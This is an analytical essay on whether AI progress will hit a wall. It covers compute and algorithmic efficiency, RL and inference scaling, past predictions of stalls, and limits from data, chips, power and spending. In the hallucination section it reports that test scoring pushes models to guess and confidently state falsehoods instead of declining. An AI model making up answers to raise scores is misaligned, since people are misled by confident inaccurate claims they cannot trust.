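| From Kaplan's balance of size and text to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |

Multiplied together, these come to a factor of about 3,400, or slightly more than a doubling each year since 2012. The first two changes, whose benefits both grow with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

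If this is right, a slowdown in compute would also slow the gains from better methods, because much of the measured gain would have come from using the transformer at ever larger scales. If compute stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop too, and a forecaster who treats the two as separate might wrongly expect methods to keep producing threefold gains a year. The choice of comparison can obscure this dependence on scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of growing models appears to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Limits on compute could also make another advance like the transformer harder to find, since its advantage might be small in experiments that use little compute.

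The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The researchers extended their LSTM results to training runs roughly 100,000 times larger than any they had tried, so a small error in the slope would change the answer greatly. For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues had looked for such changes of slope in published results and judged their effect negligible. Ho now thinks dependence on scale is important, but points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He credits better data for much of that improvement.

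Patel and Han tested the effect of data by combining the methods and text collections of different years. At their largest scale, improvements in text between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as using 12 times more compute, while improvements in methods had the same effect as using 3.7 times more. The newest methods and text together improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, but the study used only tiny models. Better text could keep improving models after compute stopped growing. But most of the gains from text came from choosing the best parts of the same public web pages, which can't go on forever. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models.

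### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Since o1, developers have also spent compute on reinforcement learning (RL) and on having models reason before each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models gave the same gain as using ten times more pre-training compute. It is unclear how much further these two methods can go.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1 to compare the gains from longer thinking time with those from more compute for reinforcement learning (RL). Raising thinking time about 100-fold increased the score on the AIME mathematics exam from roughly 20% to 80%. Raising RL compute by the same factor increased it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, as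 the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each new model from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from one such step would take about 1,000 times more thinking. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, it would take about a million times more RL.

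RL was still a bargain at first, because companies had started with so little of it. If pre-training costs 100 units and RL starts at 1, the early increases barely affect the total:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 appeared to have reached the third row, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind. He calculated that a millionfold increase from there would need five years of the world's entire electricity production.

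Thinking time has a different drawback: someone has to pay for it with every answer. If a company spends an extra $1 billion on training and the model gives 100 billion answers, the training adds one cent to the cost of each. If the company instead has the model think 30 times longer, a one-cent answer costs 30 cents, however many answers the company sells. Ord concludes that cheap gains from RL are nearly over and that the remaining gains come mostly from giving models more time to think, not from making them more intelligent.

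In early 2026, Toby Ord said in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year". The Epoch Capabilities Index has shown no sign of a slowdown, but Ord had warned that a test that ignores cost might not detect the problem.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes two objections. The first is that the price of a given ability falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Falling prices make existing abilities affordable, but they do not by themselves cover the cost of the next advance. Prices may also be falling more slowly for real work than for benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do especially well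 on benchmarks.

The other objection is that Ord had very little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and RL methods have probably improved since. In one experiment, at much lower compute than o1's, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If the slope in Ord's comparison doubled, RL would work as well as thinking time, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times more. Starting from the third row of the table, total training compute would still have to grow about 500-fold. With compute growing fourfold a year, that would take four or five years, compared with nine or ten on Ord's original figures. RL alone would still produce gains more slowly than pre-training once did.

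Ord also suspects that the cost of completing the longer tasks in METR's measurements has risen rapidly. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he points out that the time-horizon chart leaves out cost. A task that takes a person ten hours will use more compute than a one-hour task, but the person's work would also cost ten times as much. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore uses the ratio of the AI's cost to a human's cost for the same job. In a separate analysis, Redwood found that this ratio had not risen from one leading model to the next. Even when it capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months. The recent gains on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, have therefore not depended on AI becoming more expensive relative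 to people.

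## How have past predictions of a wall turned out?

Critics have warned several times since 2012 that AI progress was about to level off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draw the opposite lesson from those years. Their argument in *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2012, 2016 and 2020, researchers overcame obstacles in image recognition, Go and conversation that had held AI back for years.
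2. Far more people and money are working on the remaining obstacles than in 2012.
3. So researchers will probably overcome whatever still stands between today's AI and superintelligence.

For the second premise, they report that private investment in AI was over 20 times higher in 2025 than in 2012, with six times as many research teams and major conferences nine to ten times larger. The investor Paul Graham has noticed the same reasoning inside the industry. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* includes his remark that insiders think AGI needs several new discoveries and expect them to come "based on the past rate".

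Yudkowsky and Soares picked their three successes in hindsight. Predictions with known dates are a fairer test, because the critics named the obstacles before anyone knew what would happen. If researchers got past an obstacle just by making existing systems bigger, the critic was wrong, but if they needed a new method, the critic was right that the old one wasn't enough.

### The wall of 2018

In January 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique of neural networks with many layers. He listed ten limits of the approach and warned that it might be nearing a wall. A month earlier François Chollet, an engineer at Google, had written that gains in vision and speech had been diminishing since 2016 or 2017. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares Marcus's list to Hubert Dreyfus's critique of an earlier generation of AI programs.

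Marcus gave examples of questions that people can answer without any training, such as whether a polyester shirt would work in a salad, whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin, and how to free a rope tangled in a bicycle wheel. He thought deep learning had little to offer on such questions and that AI would also need entirely different tools. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall*, a 2018 Bloomberg column based partly on Marcus's paper, the physicist Mark Buchanan wrote that AI probably wouldn't soon "converse with us in a recognizably human way".

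OpenAI released ChatGPT less than five years later, and the chatbots of 2026 answer all of Marcus's questions easily. The transformer already existed when he wrote, but nobody had yet trained a very large one on web pages. Scale therefore explains much of the improvement, along with training on human preferences. Marcus's clearest mistake was to judge that learning without labels, the family of methods that includes next-word prediction, was useful but not a solution to these problems. He was right that deep learning needs far more data than a person does, and that is still true.

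### The price of recognising photographs

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, put a price on further progress, and Thompson's group repeated the warning in a magazine article in 2021. From published results on ImageNet photographs, they estimated that

compute needed ∝ (1 ÷ error rate)^k

with k at about 14. The best program of the time put the wrong label first on 11.5% of photographs. Cutting that to 5% means dividing the error by 2.3, and 2.3¹⁴ is about 100,000. They estimated that training such a program would cost around $100 billion instead of $1 million. The result depends heavily on k. Another way of measuring compute gave them a k of 9, which would imply only about 1,800 times more.

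Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay $100 billion. They concluded that the field would have to find much more efficient methods or stagnate. They roughly estimated that three years of improvements in methods helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so better methods alone would have taken 15 years to close the gap.

By 2022 the best published error had fallen to about 9%. Nobody is known to have reached 5%, and doing so would no longer mean much, since other researchers estimate that about 6% of the test's labels are wrong. The ImageNet forecast has therefore held up. The general warning that computing costs would soon hold back deep learning has been less accurate, because companies moved on to language models and kept multiplying the compute used to train them.

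### LeCun's table and Marcus's essay

In early 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no amount of text would teach a language model that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations, and it had learned mainly from text.

This is the best example of an obstacle overcome mostly through greater scale, although later models may have been trained on LeCun's interview. His broader objection in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* is harder to dismiss. Most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a car with millions of hours of simulated practice still couldn't drive itself properly. A model's correct answer to a question about a table doesn't explain why people need so much less practice.

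Marcus returned to the subject in a more famous essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Nautilus published in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws describe past results and might stop holding, as Moore's law of computer chips arguably had. He also cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which larger models had improved little at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one test, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 the start of a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and dies. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing found in ordinary software.

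DALL-E 2 came out a month later and GPT-4 a year later. In a post republished by Communications of the ACM, Marcus called GPT-4 both "amazing" and "a failure". He considered it a failure because it still made things up and he could see no difference in kind from GPT-3.

In March 2024, Marcus graded his own 2022 essay generously in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked nearly every claim "still true" or "pending", although several, such as the claim that AI lacks genuine comprehension, have no agreed test. He did not grade the cranberry juice example. He also wrote that driverless cars had seen no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. He did say that he would soften the essay's title slightly.

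In February 2025, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that the new reasoning models supported his view. He deserves credit for saying that AI would need techniques beyond larger language models, since o1 uses one. But that technique is additional reinforcement learning on a language model, which is still deep learning, the approach he had described in an earlier title as hitting a wall. He also counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly symbolic because its developers used fixed rules to check some answers during training. That is a weak example, since the rules only decide the reward and a neural network still does the reasoning. A better example is the common practice of letting models run ordinary computer code, which Dubach describes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* as a quiet return of symbolic tools.

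Marcus has also narrowed his claim. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argues that pure scaling has failed to produce it. He may well be right about that. But the essay also suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. If that meant progress was about to slow, the four years since are evidence against it.

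### The pre-training scare of 2024

By November 2024, some people in the AI industry shared these doubts. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* collects the main press reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told his staff in May that Orion, a model then in training, would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. But employees told The Information that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might be no better than the last flagship at coding. They said that good training text was running short, and that training on AI-written text made Orion too similar to older models.

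Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had plateaued. People took this seriously because he had long been a leading believer in scale. Obsolete points out that he also had a motive to say so, since his new company had much less money than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less.

A smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean a plateau, because scaling laws had always predicted diminishing returns. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives an example in which raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increases the share of a model's programs that work from about 65% to 75%. Orion may have fallen short of the scaling law, or it may have improved as much as the law predicted but too little to seem worth the money. OpenAI didn't publish the figures that would show which.

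The company released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the company's own tests, GPT-4.5 scored 37% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, four times GPT-4o's score but far below the 87% scored by o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Larger scale still helped, but reasoning helped much more. In an early response to the reports, CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* had argued that pre-training was only one part of development and that the later stages were still bringing gains. Obsolete also predicted that progress would continue, but more slowly. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been faster since 2024 than before.

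Sutskever may therefore have been right about pre-training, while people who inferred that AI as a whole would stall were wrong. OpenAI's o1, which relied on a different method to improve, had already been on sale for two months when the reports appeared. Even the claim about pre-training is in doubt. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in the Gemini 3 model, credited better pre-training with much of that model's improvement and said he saw no walls.

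### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and it disappointed many people. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford contrasts the shocks of GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 and o3 with the more incremental updates between and after them.

Frequent releases make each step look small even when the total gain is large, which explains much of the disappointment with GPT-5. It scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch index, far more than the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra today. But o1 and o3 had already delivered much of that improvement, and OpenAI had released o3 only four months earlier.

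Ryan Greenblatt gave a more careful reason for caution in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by then, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of about three hours. This task length was still growing faster than before, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. But the jump was much smaller than Greenblatt had hoped, so he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

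Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that pace it would have reached about six hours in February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was twice as long, but uncertain enough that his forecast could still have been right. Greenblatt never predicted a stall, and little evidence from the year after GPT-5 supports the view that it marked one.

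### Claude and Pokémon

In July 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that AI struggled with tasks that needed long-term memory and consistent planning, such as playing the video game Pokémon. They expected researchers to overcome this obstacle, probably by finding new architectures.

They were referring to a public experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s. Early versions got stuck for days. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes one that wrongly concluded it had got through a cave. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who ran the experiment, guessed that a small improvement might be enough to win.

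In May 2026, ten months after Yudkowsky and Soares's remark, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokemon. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes the attempts in between. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored the key card it needed, which was lying on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave quickly but stayed there for months because it didn't recognise the switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches, took better notes, and gave up sooner on plans that weren't working.

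Anthropic hasn't announced a new architecture behind this success, and viewers of the experiment credit several modest improvements, mainly in vision. Hershey had also changed the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Opus 4.7 could save screenshots and press more buttons at a time, but no longer had a second copy of Claude criticising its play. Nobody tested the older models with the new harness, so we can't tell how much the change mattered. *On getting unstuck* gives some credit to such tools and a lot to the model.

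The obstacle was also less general than it looked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a more helpful harness, had finished the closely related Pokémon Blue in May 2025, two months before Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. The training data for all these models included guides to the game. Anthropic later announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished another Pokémon game, FireRed, using only screenshots. qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* accepts the result but reports that the model's reasoning relied on information that was not on the screen. Success at Pokémon is therefore weak evidence that AI can plan and complete an unfamiliar job lasting weeks.

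### Predictions that were too optimistic

AI's supporters have often been wrong too. According to Bloomberg, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within a decade.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another of AlexNet's inventors, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. By 2022, according to Nautilus, AI had not replaced any radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by more than half between 2016 and 2025. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had meant only the analysis of images. In 2026 hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Many AI programs are good at finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan, but a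 radiologist also has to consider the patient's history, deal with unusual cases and advise other doctors.

Driverless cars have taken longer to develop than promised. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk promised full autonomy within about a year. Sceptics who doubted that driverless cars would ever work were also wrong, because in 2026 passengers can hail a Waymo with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. But no company sells a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

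Language models also still state falsehoods confidently, a problem known as hallucination. Marcus complained about it in 2022, and in 2025 he cited a report on tariffs by OpenAI's Deep Research tool that apparently contained invented numbers. Newer models aren't always better. On one OpenAI test of facts about people, o1 gave false answers to 16% of questions and its successor o3 to 33%.

In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI offered a partial explanation for why models guess rather than decline to answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. If tests deducted half a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.2 points on average. On a test of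 obscure facts, a small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1% and got 75% wrong, although it also got slightly more right.

Companies can therefore reduce false statements by having their models answer fewer questions, but some remain. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 still mistook a door in Pokémon for a conveyor belt, so it gave up on the building for a while.

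The date of Anthropic's own forecast is now arriving. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. One sign that AI hasn't reached this level is that models designed tests for METR and METR found none of them useful, although designing a good test is ordinary work for a leading scientist.

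### Does past success predict future success?

The table lists the main obstacles by what had happened to them by late 2026.

| Obstacle | Year of claim | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and everyday questions | 2018 | Larger models, new design and training | Under 5 years |
| The object on the moved table | 2022 | Mostly larger models | About a year |
| Reasoning in several steps | 2022 | New method (o1) | 2.5 years |
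| Smaller gains from pre-training | 2024 | New method (o1) | Already on sale |
| Finishing Pokémon | 2025 | Gradual improvement and better tools | 10 months |
| Replacing radiologists | 2016 | Remains | – |
| Driving anywhere without help | 2015 | Remains, but taxis work in some cities | – |
| 5% error on ImageNet | 2020 | Remains, but few people still try | – |
| Confident false statements | 2022 | Remains | – |

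Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would look weaker if it had started from the bottom of this table. People remember AlexNet and AlphaGo because they succeeded, while unsolved problems are easier to forget. The ten limits Marcus listed in 2018 are a useful check because he chose them without knowing the outcome. By a rough count, researchers have mostly overcome four, in transferring skills between tasks, handling sentence structure, drawing conclusions that a text doesn't state, and using background knowledge. Four remain: the need for huge amounts of data, the difficulty of seeing why a network gives an answer, answers that users can't fully trust, and the difficulty of building dependable products from such networks. The other two, distinguishing causes from correlations and coping with a changing world, are harder to judge.

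That is a good record for less than nine years, but Yudkowsky and Soares draw a conclusion about every remaining obstacle. Suppose five are left and researchers have an 80% chance of overcoming each within a decade. If the five are independent, the chance of overcoming them all in that time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

People who expect progress to continue can reasonably reply that the obstacles aren't independent, because one advance can remove several. For example, reinforcement learning on reasoning improved AI's performance in mathematics, programming and science together. AI also doesn't have to overcome every weakness to become extremely powerful. A system that sometimes states falsehoods could still do valuable AI research if it can run experiments and check its results. On this view, the only obstacles that matter are those that keep AI from improving AI.

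The remaining obstacles may also be harder than the earlier ones, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, and those left are still unsolved after a great deal of work. In 2013 researchers showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make a network misread it. Thirteen years later there is still no complete defence. On the other hand, Go had also looked very hard for decades, and in 2015 hardly anyone could have told from that history that programs would soon beat the best players.

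The growth in effort supports both sides. More researchers and money make a solution more likely, but past successes needed that growth, which was 20-fold over 13 years, or about 26% a year. If each new obstacle takes more work than the last, progress could slow even if spending stays at today's high level. The second premise should compare the growth in effort with the growth in difficulty, which nobody has measured, rather than effort in 2025 with effort in 2012.

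A simple calculation shows how much confidence the record can support by itself. Suppose that a stall has the same chance of starting each year, and that at the outset we considered every value of that chance equally likely. After m years without a stall, the probability of n more is

(m + 1) ÷ (m + n + 1)

It has been 14 years since AlexNet, so the formula gives a 75% probability (15 ÷ 20) of five more years without a stall, and 60% of ten more. The failed predictions of a wall are a reason to doubt the next one, but it still has a substantial chance of being right. The formula uses only the length of the run. Someone who knew whether the supply of chips, data and money could keep growing would have a much better basis for a forecast.

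## Could data, chips, electricity or money run out, or be cut off?

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown fourfold a year for a decade, a rate that nothing physical can sustain for long. Genewein and colleagues attribute this growth to spending on AI hardware, which has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and to the amount of computing each dollar buys, which has risen about 1.5-fold a year. Developers have also needed ever more text and electricity. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that bottlenecks in data or energy will slow progress or bring it to a plateau by 2030, but also that progress will continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically.

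### How much text is left?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how much public text is available for training. They started with the roughly 500 trillion tokens on web pages that search engines index. Perhaps 10% to 40% of that text is good enough to use. Training on the same page several times also helps, which they treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. Mid-range values would give 500 × 0.2 × 4 = 400 trillion tokens. Their calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives about 300 trillion, though the true figure could be anywhere from a third of that to three times as much.

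Using all of it at the usual 20 tokens per parameter would mean training a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes

6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is about 54 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers will reach that level in mid-2028, close to the study's central estimate. The study gives an 80% chance that this will happen between 2026 and 2032. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, which takes the same dates from Stanford University's AI Index, suggests that AI may be nearing a "structural ceiling".

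The date depends heavily on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. Many train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. With 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, they would use up the same 300 trillion tokens in about autumn 2026. The size of the stock is also debatable. In the first version of their study, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected good text to run out before 2026. They had counted mainly books, scientific papers and similar sources, but other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages worked just as well.

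Owners can also withhold text. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that within a year, websites had barred AI companies' crawlers from about 5% of C4, a widely used training collection, and from more than 28% of its most important sources. Authors have also sued, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Large companies can afford such sums, so legal limits are more likely to make text expensive than to cut it off.

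### Repeated and synthetic data

Developers who run short of new text can use the old text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure how much repetition helps. According to their formula, a collection of U tokens that a model reads once and then repeats R times is worth

U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

tokens of fresh text.

| Times the model reads the text | Worth, in collections of fresh text |
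|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as having four times as much text, but even endless repetition is worth only about 16 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues had already counted a factor of three to five from repetition, which leaves about another factor of four. Four times as much text is the right amount for a training run with 16 times as much compute, which is two more years of growth. The largest models in the repetition study had only 9 billion parameters, so the numbers may differ for today's models.

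Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by AI. Its best-known danger is model collapse, in which unusual words and facts disappear and errors build up over many generations of models. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of human text, and a model writes 1,000 words to train its successor. Even if the model picks the word with exactly the right probability, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it won't appear. The successor then never learns the word and can't pass it on.

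Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that training language models on the output of earlier models can degrade them. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a copy on the first model's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept just 10% of the original articles in each round.

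AI companies have no reason to throw their human text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the old data stays, the error after n generations is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times its original value, a sum that never exceeds 1.65. They saw the same contrast in small language models. Collapse is therefore a real effect of a procedure that companies can easily avoid.

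Synthetic text that doesn't cause collapse may still teach a model nothing new. Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) had a model rephrase web pages. Training only on the rephrased pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones. But when there was a lot of data, a model trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster. The method still needs human text to rephrase.

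Synthetic data is most useful when something other than the model can check it, as with AlphaZero's games against itself or a reasoning model's attempts at mathematics problems. Genewein and colleagues think that training on self-generated experience, in simulations and in the real world, may get AI past a data shortage fairly smoothly. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, but a model can't learn what happened in a 19th-century village by generating more text about it, and no computer can score the judgement that a good manager or scientist needs. A shortage of human text would therefore probably make progress more uneven before stopping it.

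### People need less data and less power

*But won't we run out of data*, an If Anyone Builds It essay by the same authors as the essay on obstacles, replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. A common estimate is that a child has heard or read about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many.

Yann LeCun objects that this comparison ignores the other senses. He calculates that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so sight can't be the main explanation. Evolution might have supplied some of the missing knowledge, but the human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, far too little to hold a library. The comparison is still good evidence that much more efficient learning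 is possible.

This is weak evidence about when anyone will achieve such data efficiency in a machine. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy, but physicists have been trying to build a fusion power plant since the 1950s without success. According to the essay, a data shortage will slow AI only until researchers invent more efficient methods, but that could take one year or thirty. If the data needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, as the compute needed has by some estimates, closing a 150,000-fold gap would take about 11 years. Nobody has shown that data needs are falling that fast.

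The essay makes a similar argument about electricity. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence can't inherently require a power station. AI data centres have a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, enough to run 296 million human bodies, according to AI Index figures reported in Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026). According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the best AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. But if the compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold in a year, their electricity use still rises almost threefold.

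### Chips, memory and electricity

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run possible by 2030. They considered four constraints separately. One, latency, is the time chips need to exchange results at each step of training. The steps have to happen one after another, so beyond some point extra chips don't make the run any faster.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP (central estimate) |
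|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ |

Each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or so. Electricity sets the lowest limit, but it would still allow a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach that limit in late 2029.

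To estimate how much power such a run would need, Sevilla and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on chips that drew about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times more compute. They expected chips to be four times more efficient by then, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times longer. Together these cut the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need 27 × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

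AI data centres already have about five times that capacity in total. But it is spread across many companies and sites, and much of it serves customers instead of training new models. A developer would have to build several gigawatts at one site or link distant sites with very fast connections. Meta has announced a site in Louisiana that it plans to expand to 5 gigawatts.

The difficulty is getting power to data centres quickly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 had requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that a power shortage and higher borrowing costs made data centres slower and more expensive to build this year. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines.

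Data centres could also use less power when demand peaks. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at the busiest times. That is more than twice the power capacity of all AI data centres today. Local power lines might still be too weak to carry the extra load.

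Such measures can't support exponential growth for long. Drawing 29.6 gigawatts all year uses about 260 terawatt-hours, a little under 1% of the world's electricity. If that use doubled every year, it would reach about a quarter of today's world output in five years. A shortage of electricity is therefore unlikely to stop AI progress suddenly, but it will probably keep compute from growing at its present rate far into the 2030s.

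Chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. To produce one token, a language model must read all the parameters it uses. If it uses 70 billion, at one byte each, a chip that reads 3,350 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. Processing many users' requests together produces more tokens per read, but memory still limits how fast models run. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its output for 2026.

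Scarcity encourages people to find substitutes. Investing News Network reports that Google's TurboQuant, a method for running models with far less memory, caused memory-chip shares to fall. If the saving is large, existing chips can serve more customers. The saving can also increase total demand by making AI cheaper, as one analyst argued at the time.

A sudden cut-off is a more serious danger than a gradual shortage. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or blockade could stop most of the supply for years, because new factories take a long time to build and depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Existing data centres would keep working, but training runs could hardly grow.

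China has been partly cut off since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was chips, not money. Even so, Chinese models nearly caught up, and Computer Weekly puts the lead of Anthropic's best model over them at 2.7% in March 2026. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI can keep improving through a chip shortage, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, bought permitted versions and learned from foreign models. In a worldwide shortage, companies could not rely on learning from more advanced models elsewhere.

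### Can spending keep growing?

If the AI industry spent $500 billion on hardware and data centres in one year and multiplied that amount by 2.5 each year, it would be spending about $49 trillion a year five years later. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. Spending growth must therefore slow within a few years, even if AI is very profitable.

To estimate the effect, we can multiply the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use: 2.5 for spending, 1.5 for hardware and 3 for better methods. Effective compute then grows about 11 times a year. If each tenfold increase is always worth the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slower growth would have these effects:

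| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 11 times | 14 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 9 |
| Spending stops growing, methods improve half as fast | 2.6 times | 5–6 |
| Spending and methods both stop improving | 1.5 times | 2 |

This crude calculation suggests that flat spending alone would slow progress but not stall it. Progress would nearly stall only if methods also stopped improving, which could happen if better methods depend on ever larger experiments. Work by Gundlach and colleagues on transformers suggests that they partly do.

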